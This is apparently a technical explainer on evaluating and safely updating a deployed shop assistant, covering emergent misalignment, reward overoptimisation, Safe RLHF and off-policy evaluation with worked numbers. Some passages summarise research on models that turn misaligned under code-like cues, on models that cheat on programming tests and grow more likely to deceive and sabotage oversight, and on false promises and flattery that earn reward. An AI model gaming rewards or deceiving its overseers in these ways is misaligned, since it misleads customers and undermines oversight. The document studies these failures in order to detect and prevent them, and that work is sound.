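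Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment was worst on prompts that the original model had represented internally as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and misalignment averaged −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. If these findings hold for ordinary updates, a developer could test most heavily on the prompts closest to the new data.

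### Stopping early and mixing in good examples

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. The open models usually learned to write flawed code before they became misaligned in other ways. After 8 of its 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Early stopping works only if the developer tests for misalignment during training.

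Kaczér and colleagues compared several changes to training, including a KL penalty and replay, which mixes examples of good behaviour into the new data. They chose some of these examples at random. For others, they left out refusals and selected answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B gave misaligned answers to general questions. Each figure comes from one training run.

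| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 5% random examples | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% selected examples | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The penalty reduced misalignment sharply, but it also prevented some useful learning. On algebra problems that gave new meanings to the arithmetic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 1% at most. The original model almost never gave the required answers, so a model had to move far from the original to produce them. On questions in Faroese, which the original model also failed, the penalty did no harm. Replay did not prevent learning on either task.

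A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, which resembled the coding data. It was still 22% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% flawed code.

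Correcting the model afterwards had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues added up to 10,000 and found that models could still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds to the training data an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as its normal conduct. This worked on standard questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction could still trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. These remedies may still be worth using because they often make the bad behaviour rarer, but a developer should also test with prompts that resemble the suspect training data.

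### Training against negative flips

A developer that knows which answers it wants to keep can include them in the training objective. A limit on the number of negative flips is awkward to use directly, because the count changes in whole numbers while training adjusts the weights gradually. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Yuqing Xie and colleagues therefore replaced the limit in 2021 with a distillation term, which penalises the new model when its output probabilities differ from the old model's. A developer can apply this term mainly to cases that the old model got right, so that the new model doesn't copy the old one's mistakes.

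Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) applied this aim to language models by training a compatibility adapter, a small set of additional weights that brings the new model's behaviour closer to the old one's. Without the adapter, some updates had negative flip rates above 60%, and updates with smaller gains had more negative flips. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced the rate from 10.3% to 6.1%. It helped most when the two versions performed about equally well, and it mostly preserved the gain from the update.

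Later work has addressed more specific causes of regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* studies image classifiers that must learn additional categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the model scores the correct category above the other old ones, and uses distillation to keep accuracy on the new categories from falling as a result.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often solved a problem partway through training but failed it at the end. Drawing several attempts from different saved versions, instead of only the last, raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 4 to 19 percentage points. Using this method requires keeping the saved versions and having a way to recognise the correct answer.

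Another option is to keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, this repaired 29% of the negative flips (requests that the old model got right and the new one got wrong) on a programming benchmark and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other updates, it repaired 15% to 40% of flips, depending on the task and the signal used to choose requests, but brought no clear overall gain because the old model also failed some requests that the new one would have solved. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand might do worse.

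### A separate model of harm

A single reward model combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so an update can make a language model more helpful but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues separated the two in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They used one set of human comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and another to train a cost model for harm. The language model is then trained to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using the Lagrangian method with an adjustable weight λ on the cost.

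Safe RLHF also includes a KL penalty, which it splits equally between the reward and the cost. It then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ:

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL

If λ rises from 0 to 3, the weight on the reward falls from 1 to 1/4 and the weight on the cost rises from 0 to 3/4. The weight on KL stays the same, so putting more weight on harm does not weaken the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

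The limit applies to the average cost. If misleading a customer has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the shop's model could meet the limit while misleading every customer in a group that makes up 1% of the total. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors. High-confidence RLHF requires a statistical guarantee that the limit holds, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces the limit during training with a fixed penalty rather than the adjustable one. All these methods depend on the cost model detecting harm correctly.

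### Faulty rewards under a KL limit

The calculation for the courier offer also applies to a false promise that a late parcel will arrive tomorrow. If 5% of responses make that promise and earn 0.2 more reward for it, their share also rises to 28% when β = 0.1, because the penalty does not depend on whether the reward is deserved. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was an imperfect reward of this type.

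Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model increased, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation.

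For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when KL is 7.4 and returns to zero when KL is about 55. (KL here covers a whole response, so it can be much larger than for a single token.) A KL limit of 5 would stop this model while its gold score was still rising, but a limit of 60 would let it become worse than the reference.

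The peak is hard to find because in practice the developer sees the proxy score, not the gold one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. A developer therefore needs fresh human judgements during training to see when real quality stops improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

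Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail much more completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one response in a million has an error that adds 1,000 to its reward. Raising the share of such responses to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward, at a KL of 0.08. If one response in a trillion has an error of a million, raising its share to 0.01% adds 100 at a KL of 0.002. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while KL shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the responses stay the same, so the model is no more useful than before.

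When errors are light-tailed, extreme cases become rare so quickly that this strategy isn't worthwhile. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), raising the share of responses with an error of 1,000 to 1% still adds 10 to the reward, but the KL is now about 9.9. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can make the best policy as useful as desired. The reward models they tested seemed to have such errors, so the complete failure is more of a concern for future rewards than for those models. The failure also cannot happen with a reward that is always 0 or 1, like the shop's, though the false promise can.

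Many developers now use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. Luo and colleagues note that some recent methods, including GSPO, have dropped the KL penalty to let the model learn more. A checkable reward can still be faulty, because code can pass a test without doing what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, but the models did become more likely to deceive and sabotage oversight.

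## Estimating a new policy's value from the old policy's logs

After training its October candidate, the shop can use off-policy evaluation (OPE) to estimate the candidate's performance from September's logs before deploying it to any customers.

Suppose a shop sends one of two replies to customers who want to return an item. Reply A links to the returns page and solves 50% of cases. Reply B explains the form step by step and solves 60%. The baseline gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the candidate reverses these proportions. The baseline therefore solves 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 51% of cases, and the candidate would solve 59%. The shop doesn't know the two success rates, but it has logs of 10,000 cases.

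### Why replaying the logs is biased

The average outcome in the logs, about 0.51, is the baseline's performance. To estimate the candidate's performance, the shop might try replaying the logs. It would let the candidate choose a reply for every logged case, then keep only the cases where that choice matches the reply the customer got.

The baseline and the candidate both choose A in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases, and both choose B in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Replay keeps only these cases, so half are A and half are B, and their success rate is 55% rather than the candidate's true 59%. More logs would not fix this, because which cases are kept depends on how often the baseline chooses each action, as well as how often the candidate does. Replay would give the right answer only if the baseline had chosen A and B equally often.

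Replay also fails in longer conversations. Once the candidate's choice differs from the logged one, the rest of the record shows how a customer reacted to a message the candidate would not have sent. If the shop kept only complete matches, it would keep about one in 28 million conversations with ten such choices.

### Weighting the logged outcomes

Importance sampling keeps every case but counts some more heavily than others. Each case gets an importance weight, the same ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips. The weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for reply A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for reply B. The estimate is

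(1/n) × sum over cases of (weight × reward)

If the logs contain 9,000 A cases with 4,500 solved and 1,000 B cases with 600 solved, the estimate is (4,500/9 + 600 × 9)/10,000 = 0.59.

This estimate requires no model of how customers behave. According to *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021), it does require the baseline's probability for each logged action, as well as overlap, meaning that the baseline has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If both conditions hold, the estimate is unbiased, that is, correct on average across the datasets the shop might have collected.

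The drawback is high variance, because most of the estimate comes from the 1,000 B cases, each counted nine times. The variance per case is 4.52, about 19 times the 0.24 in a live test of the candidate. With 10,000 logged cases, the estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A live test would reach the same standard error with about 540 cases.

Some of this variance is easy to remove. Suppose that by chance the logs contain 1,050 B cases instead of 1,000, with the same success rates as before. The estimate rises to 0.617, although neither reply has done any better. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

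sum of (weight × reward) / sum of weights

With 1,050 B cases, this gives 0.590. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that disappears as the logs grow, but it always lies within the range of the observed rewards, whereas the plain estimate can exceed 100%.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes the effective sample size, a common measure of how much information the weighted logs contain. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² ≈ 8.1, so the 10,000 logs give about as much information as 10,000/8.1 ≈ 1,230 live cases. The standard error falls to 1.4 points.

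For a conversation with several replies, the weight is the product of the weights of all the replies. Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by leaving out weights that cannot matter. A reply cannot affect a reward that came before it, so each reward needs only the weights up to its own step:

sum over steps t of γ^(t−1) × (product of the weights up to step t) × (reward at step t)

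Jiang and Li report in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that researchers consider the self-normalised form of this estimator the most practical in the importance-sampling family. It helps most when rewards arrive throughout an episode. The shop's only reward comes at the end, when the customer confirms a solution, so the estimate still depends on the weight from every step.

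Weighting can also estimate the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. Chandak and colleagues estimate the probability of a return below a given level by adding up the weights of all episodes with returns below that level and dividing by n. Repeating this for every level gives the distribution. The shop could use it to estimate a guard-rail metric such as the 5% CVaR of waiting time, though that estimate would depend on far fewer cases than the average does.

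### Predicting outcomes with a fitted model

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses the logs to learn the value of each action under the candidate. Q is the usual symbol for that value. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Start by predicting a value of zero for every action in every state.
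2. For each logged step, calculate a target: the reward, plus γ times the average predicted value of the actions in the next state, weighted by the candidate's probabilities.
3. Fit a model that predicts these targets from the state and action, usually by minimising the squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The first round estimates the immediate reward, the second adds the reward one step later, and so on. The final estimate averages the predictions over the starting states in the logs, again weighting actions by the candidate policy's probabilities.

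For a single reply, FQE estimates the two success rates and calculates 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. The standard error is 1.4 points, the same as for self-normalised weighting. FQE does not need the baseline's probabilities, and it does not multiply anything by a large weight.

However, the model can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Suppose it receives only a summary such as "explained how to return an item", which is the same for A and B. It then predicts a 51% success rate for both replies, so the FQE estimate for the candidate is also 51%, with a standard error of only 0.5 percentage points. Jiang and Li warn that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

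Fitting by squared error is also unreliable when rare rewards are very large, as with the £27 profit from one voucher customer. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested this with rewards from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. Across 400 trials, a method that learned the quantiles of the return always gave an estimate between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates wrongly fell outside that range.

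### Correcting the model with the logs

Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, the estimate is

predicted value of the candidate + average of [weight × (reward − predicted reward)]

Suppose the shop uses the faulty model that predicts 0.51 for both replies. In the logs, A does 0.01 worse than predicted and B does 0.09 better. The correction is 0.9 × (1/9) × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 9 × 0.09 = 0.08, which raises the estimate from 0.51 to 0.59.

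Jiang and Li extended this to sequences by working backwards from the last step. The estimate from step t onwards is

V + weight × (reward + γ × estimate from step t + 1 − Q)

where V is the model's predicted value of the state, Q is its predicted value of the logged action, and the weight covers only the reply at step t. If every prediction is zero, this becomes per-decision importance sampling.

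The estimator is called "doubly robust" because of how it behaves when the shop has to estimate both the baseline's probabilities and the values. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the probabilities or the value model is right. If the shop uses the logged probabilities instead, the estimate is unbiased whatever the value model predicts, provided the shop has not used the same logs to train the candidate or the value model. Importance sampling also requires logs that were not used to train the candidate. The shop should therefore set aside some of September's conversations before training begins.

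| Method, with 10,000 logs | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the logs | 0.51 | 0.5 points |
| Importance sampling | 0.59 | 2.1 points |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.59 | 1.4 points |
| FQE, correct model | 0.59 | 1.4 points |
| FQE, model that merges A and B | 0.51 | 0.5 points |
| Doubly robust, model that merges A and B | 0.59 | 1.4 points |

A perfect model would barely improve the doubly robust result. Jiang and Li prove that such a model removes only the variance caused by the baseline's random choice of actions. The variance from chance in the rewards remains, multiplied by the squared weights. In the example, the shop has only about 1,000 observations of the candidate's usual reply, so no method can estimate that reply's success rate very precisely.

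### The curse of horizon

Suppose each conversation contains ten such decisions, independent of one another, and each successful one earns a reward of 1. The candidate's true undiscounted expected return is 5.9. The mean squared weight is about 8.1 per decision, so for the whole conversation it is about 8.1¹⁰, or more than a billion. By the effective-sample-size formula, the shop would need over a billion logged conversations to learn as much as it would from a single live conversation with the candidate.

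The candidate gives reply B at least eight times in 93% of its conversations, while the baseline does so in about one in 2.7 million. A set of 10,000 logs therefore has a 99.6% chance of containing no such conversation, in which case the importance-sampling estimate averages 0.4 instead of 5.9. If one does appear, its weight is at least 531,441, and it adds 300 or more to an estimate that should be 5.9. The method is still unbiased because the rare, very high estimates balance the usual low ones, but that is little help to a shop with a single dataset.

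Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. Per-decision weighting limits this growth for early rewards, but the tenth reward is still multiplied by all ten weights. Self-normalised weighting keeps the estimate in a sensible range, though the estimate often depends on only one or two conversations. The doubly robust estimate would have a theoretical standard error of about 180 even with a perfect value model. In most datasets the weights on late decisions are close to zero, so the correction would not reveal a mistake in the model's predictions for those decisions.

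The size of the update matters as much as the length of the conversation. If the candidate gave A 85% of the time and B 15%, the mean squared weight would be about 1.03 per decision and 1.3 over ten decisions, and 10,000 logged conversations would give about as precise an estimate as 7,600 live ones. Limiting how far training can move the policy therefore also makes the new policy easier to evaluate. In a controlled test, Voloshin and colleagues found that lengthening the episodes made estimates 10 times less accurate, while increasing the difference between the policies by a comparable amount made them 100 times less accurate.

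Marginalised weights avoid multiplying along the conversation. They replace the product with a single ratio for each state and action:

how often the candidate would be in that state and take that action / how often the baseline does

In the ten-decision example, earlier replies don't affect later situations, so this ratio is 1/9 or 9 at every step. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error is then about 0.07 on an expected return of 5.9.

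State-based weights work only if the recorded state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. If an early reply makes a customer angry and the logs do not record anger, the weights will be wrong. Chandak and colleagues note that exponential variance may be unavoidable when the recorded state is incomplete.

The shop must also estimate the ratio, because its logs contain the probability of each reply but not the probability of reaching each state under the candidate. One approach is to find weights that make the flow of conversations into each state consistent with the candidate's choices in the states before it. Voloshin and colleagues found that a method of this type was highly competitive over long episodes when they could list every state in a table. When the states were images, a suitable measure of similarity was hard to choose, and the method could do worse than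 other fitted models.

### How the estimators compare in tests

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was clearly best. They counted how often each one came within 10% of the most accurate estimator. MAGIC combined with FQE did so most often, at 30.0%, compared with 23.7% for FQE alone, 19.0% for marginalised weighting and 4.7% for per-decision self-normalised weighting. MAGIC uses the doubly robust correction for part of an episode and relies on the fitted model for the rest.

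The doubly robust methods often did worse than a fitted model alone when outcomes were random and data were limited, or when the researchers had to estimate the baseline's probabilities. They did much better when the model lacked important information about the state. In Enduro, a long Atari driving game with sparse rewards, none of the fitted models convincingly beat the plain average of the logs.

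In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested the methods on simulated robots and withheld the baseline's probabilities. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the correct order, 0 if the order is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. The rank correlation was 0.69 on data that covered the policies' behaviour well and 0.25 on more realistic data with patchier coverage.

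FQE and learned simulators clearly beat importance weighting on the well-covered data. On the patchier data, FQE had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. Fu and colleagues also noticed that when FQE failed on some of the well-covered tasks, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. This error is particularly bad for a release test because it favours the candidates the test should stop.

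*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses language-model agents, which take a series of actions in text. It tests six combinations of logs and agents on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The paper's method trains a world model on the logs and lets the new agent act in that simulation, one step at a time. The table gives each method's average rank correlation.

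| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| World model | +0.82 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | +0.48 |
| FQE | +0.10 |
| Simple fitted value model | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

The weights in these tests spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so the failure of plain weighting is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the apparent success of self-normalised weighting to rounding errors. The results for the world model are promising but come from few policies. Five of the six tests compared just five versions of an agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. In one of these five tests, the 95% interval for the world model's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Two monthly versions of a working assistant would differ much more subtly than these agents did.

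A correct ranking would also not be enough to check the SPI criterion. If the shop tolerates a loss of two percentage points, it needs an accurate estimate of the difference between the candidate and the baseline, and rank correlation does not measure how accurate that estimate is.

### Intervals that use simulated conversations

A simulator trained on the logs can produce any number of artificial conversations, but it may be systematically wrong. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to use such data and still get a valid confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of datasets.

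DR-PPI estimates a policy's overall value. It splits the logs in half, trains a simulator on one half and uses the other to measure the simulator's error:

average simulated return + average over held-out episodes of (weighted real return − simulated return from the same starting state)

It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the simulator's predictions are too high, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

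The other method, CP-Gen, estimates the new policy's value from one starting state, such as a conversation that opens with a report of a damaged item. It compares real and simulated returns from similar starting states, weights the differences to reflect the new policy, and adds the range of the middle 95% to the simulated value.

Mandyam and colleagues tested DR-PPI and CP-Gen on simulations of inventory control, sepsis treatment and a running robot, and on hospital records of patients who received potassium. They repeated each test 25 or 50 times. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of runs for DR-PPI and 92% to 98% for CP-Gen.

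Simply adding simulated episodes to the real ones before importance sampling gave much narrower intervals, but they missed the true value in all four settings. In the sepsis simulation, where the true value was −0.56, the interval was only 0.008 wide. The many simulated patients had narrowed it without making the estimate more accurate.

DR-PPI's intervals were clearly narrower than those of ordinary importance sampling only in the sepsis simulation, where their width was 1.19, compared with 1.48 for the better of two standard versions of importance sampling. A doubly robust estimate without simulated episodes had an interval width of 1.23 there. For the hospital records, DR-PPI's interval was also 1.19 wide, although the true value was only 0.746. An interval that wide may be valid, but it could not show whether a new treatment policy was slightly better or much worse than the old one.

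The methods also depend on accurate records of the probability that the old policy would choose each action. In the inventory simulation, the old policy chose each of 11 actions about 9% of the time. When Mandyam and colleagues changed most of the recorded probabilities by one percentage point, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 96% to 90% for DR-PPI and from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen. In practice, Mandyam and colleagues also cap very large weights, which introduces a bias that their proofs do not cover.

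### Language models and agents

If the shop's assistant writes its own replies, each token is a decision, and the weight of a reply is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose the candidate differs so little from the baseline that the mean squared weight is 1.05 per token. If this holds independently at every token, the mean squared weight of a 200-token reply is about 17,000, so 10,000 logged replies are worth less than one live reply. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that developers avoid this problem in training by using the weight of one token at a time. That approximation can be good enough to guide small training steps, but it does not give an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance.

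The baseline's probabilities may also be missing or wrong. Fu and colleagues point out that companies often cannot log them when a system mixes learned choices with hand-written business rules. A company can compute afterwards how likely a language model was to write a recorded reply, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) cautions that the reliability of the result depends on how the model's provider built the interface. Companies that run their own models can have a similar problem. *Advantage Matching* (2026) used responses generated with vLLM, a program for running language models, and their average weight deviated from 1, the value it should have if the probabilities are right and the overlap is good.

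Another difficulty is that language models have an almost unlimited number of possible replies, and few of them appear in the logs more than once. *OTROPE* (2026) represents texts as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and corrects for the difference between the policies in that space without using probabilities. The shop could then use the outcome of a logged reply to estimate that of a similar one. But as Liu and colleagues observe, two texts that differ only in a negation may be close together in such a space and have completely different consequences. An example is "We have approved your refund" and "We have not approved your refund."

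*Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that standard OPE assumes nobody can run the new policy, which need not be true of a language model. Unlike a hospital testing a new treatment, the shop can run its candidate without affecting anyone, by having it write replies to September's opening messages and not sending them. This shows what the candidate would write, but not how customers would react.

To fill that gap, the shop could use another model as a judge, after calibrating the judge's scores against real outcomes in the logs. This avoids sequence weights for single replies, though for longer conversations the shop must also simulate the customer's next message. The calibration is based on the baseline's replies and may not hold for the candidate's. If the judge scores flattery too highly and the candidate flatters more than the baseline did, the estimate can rank the candidate higher even though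 it would leave customers worse off.

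## Checking whether the logs can support the estimate

An estimate from old logs can be precise and still be wrong. Before relying on one, the shop has to consider five assumptions: that the baseline sometimes took each action the candidate would take, that the recorded probabilities are right, that no unrecorded factor influenced both the reply and the outcome, that conditions stay the same, and that the reward measures what the shop cares about. The shop can test the first two fairly well with the logs, but it needs outside information to check the other three.

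### Overlap

Suppose the September assistant never offered vouchers on orders above £100, but the candidate would. The shop can measure this gap by adding up the probability that the candidate gives to replies the September assistant never uses. If the total is 20%, the average importance weight will be about 0.8 instead of 1. Ordinary importance sampling counts the missing fifth as failures, while the self-normalised version assumes it would succeed at the same rate as the rest. If the candidate's other replies solve 70% of their cases, the two estimates are 56% and 70%. The true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, and the shop cannot narrow that range using the logs.

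More often, there is little overlap. Suppose that of 1,000 logged conversations, 999 have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500. The effective sample size is about 4, and one customer accounts for half of the self-normalised estimate. If the assistant solved that customer's case and half of the others, the estimate is 75%. Capping all weights at 10 lowers it to 51%. The shop should therefore look at its largest weights and try several caps.

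The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high because the most important cases are missing from the logs. Suppose the baseline offers a voucher once in 100,000 cases, and the candidate would offer it half the time and otherwise behave like the baseline. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 logs contain no voucher. Every logged case then has a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 10,000, the same as the number of logs. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is about 0.5 instead of 1.

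### Recorded probabilities

The average weight can also reveal errors in the logged probabilities. In the returns example, the baseline explains the form to 10% of customers, according to the logs, and the candidate would explain it to 90%. Suppose a forgotten business rule had raised the baseline's actual rate to 12%. Importance sampling would then estimate the candidate's success rate as 70% instead of 59%. The average weight would be 1.18, which is more than six standard errors above 1 with 10,000 logs.

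A more direct check is to take all the cases where the recorded probability of a reply was 10% and see whether about 10% of those customers received it. The shop should repeat this for different times of day and groups of customers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figure.

Some logs contain no probabilities. Zhao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms for Personalized News Recommendation*, reconstructed them for a public set of news-reading logs by assuming the site ranked articles by a position-based rule. The plain and self-normalised estimates were close. This shows only that the average weight was near 1, because the self-normalised estimate is the plain one divided by the average weight. It doesn't establish Zhao's inference that the old and new policies overlapped reasonably well. Both estimates also depend on the same assumed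 probabilities, so an error in those probabilities could make both wrong.

### Hidden causes

If software picks each reply at random, using only recorded information and recorded probabilities, no hidden factor can influence the choice. But when people make the decision or override it, they respond to things that aren't in the logs. If one of those things also affects the outcome, statisticians call it a confounder.

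Suppose the shop's staff decide which complaints go to a specialist and which get a standard reply. They can tell from a customer's tone which cases will be hard, and they send 80% of the hard cases to the specialist but only 20% of the easy ones. The logs don't record tone. Half of the 10,000 cases are hard, and the results are:

| Cases solved | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 3,350 of 5,000 (67%) |
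| Standard reply | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 4,000 of 5,000 (80%) |

The specialist does better with both kinds of case but has a lower overall success rate because most of the hard cases go to the specialist. A candidate policy that sends everyone the standard reply would have an estimated success rate of 80% based on the logs, compared with 73.5% under the present arrangement. Its true success rate is 65%, so deploying it would lower the success rate by 8.5 points instead of raising it by the estimated 6.5.

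None of the earlier checks would catch this. The largest weight is 2, the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 5,000. Importance sampling, a fitted model and the doubly robust estimator all give 80%, with a standard error of about half a point for the self-normalised estimate. More logs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain that statistics alone cannot establish that a dataset includes every confounder. They recommend asking the people who make the decisions what they take into account. The shop could also have software assign replies to 500 cases at random. About 250 customers would get the standard reply, which would solve about 65% of their cases, with a standard error of 3 points, and that would be enough to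 show that the 80% estimate was wrong.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When random assignment isn't possible, sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change the conclusion. Let p be the probability of the standard reply according to the logs, and let Λ be the largest factor by which a hidden cause could multiply or divide the odds of that reply. For a candidate that always gives the standard reply, the correct weight of each logged case lies in this range:

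1 + (1 − p)/(Λp) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Λ(1 − p)/p

To find the lowest plausible success rate, the shop gives every solved case the smallest weight in the range and every unsolved case the largest, then calculates the self-normalised estimate. In the example, p is 0.5 and the standard reply solved 80% of its logged cases, so the result simplifies to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2Λ).

| Λ | Range for the true probability of a standard reply | Lowest plausible success rate |
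|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 77% |
| 1.44 | 41% to 59% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 50% |

At Λ = 1.44, the apparent gain could disappear. The true value of Λ is 4, because staff gave the standard reply to 20% of hard cases and 80% of easy ones. The true success rate of 65% is above the lower limit of 50% because that limit is calculated for the worst possible hidden cause.

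The shop would not know the true Λ, so it has to judge what is plausible, using the effects of the factors it records as one guide. If the value of an order changes the odds of a standard reply by a factor of 2, a customer's tone could easily matter as much, and the shop should not trust the gain.

The uncertainty compounds over several decisions. If p = 0.5 and Λ = 1.44 at each step, the correct weight for a ten-decision conversation could be anywhere from about one-fifth of the calculated weight to about seven times it.

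### Changed conditions and the wrong reward

The shop can look for past changes by comparing early and late September, but the logs cannot show a courier strike in October. They also don't show changes that the candidate would cause. If it hands four times as many customers to staff, the queue will grow, and handovers will work less well than they did in September.

The logs also can't be used to detect a faulty reward if they contain no other measure of success. The shop can contact a random sample of customers a week later and ask whether their problem was really solved. It should sample each type of reply separately, because a false promise of delivery may look successful much more often than an honest reply.

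### Trying the method on known policies

The shop can test its whole procedure by using August's logs to estimate how the September assistant would perform, then comparing the estimate with what happened in September. This could reveal a failure of any assumption except the one about the reward. A good result is most reassuring if the October update is no larger than the September one.

Another test is to evaluate an obviously bad policy, such as one that chooses replies at random. If the method ranks that policy above the baseline, its favorable estimate for the candidate is little evidence that the candidate is better. Such tests exposed serious problems in medical research.

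### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they don't know the best balance between the two. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy in hospital records (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere.

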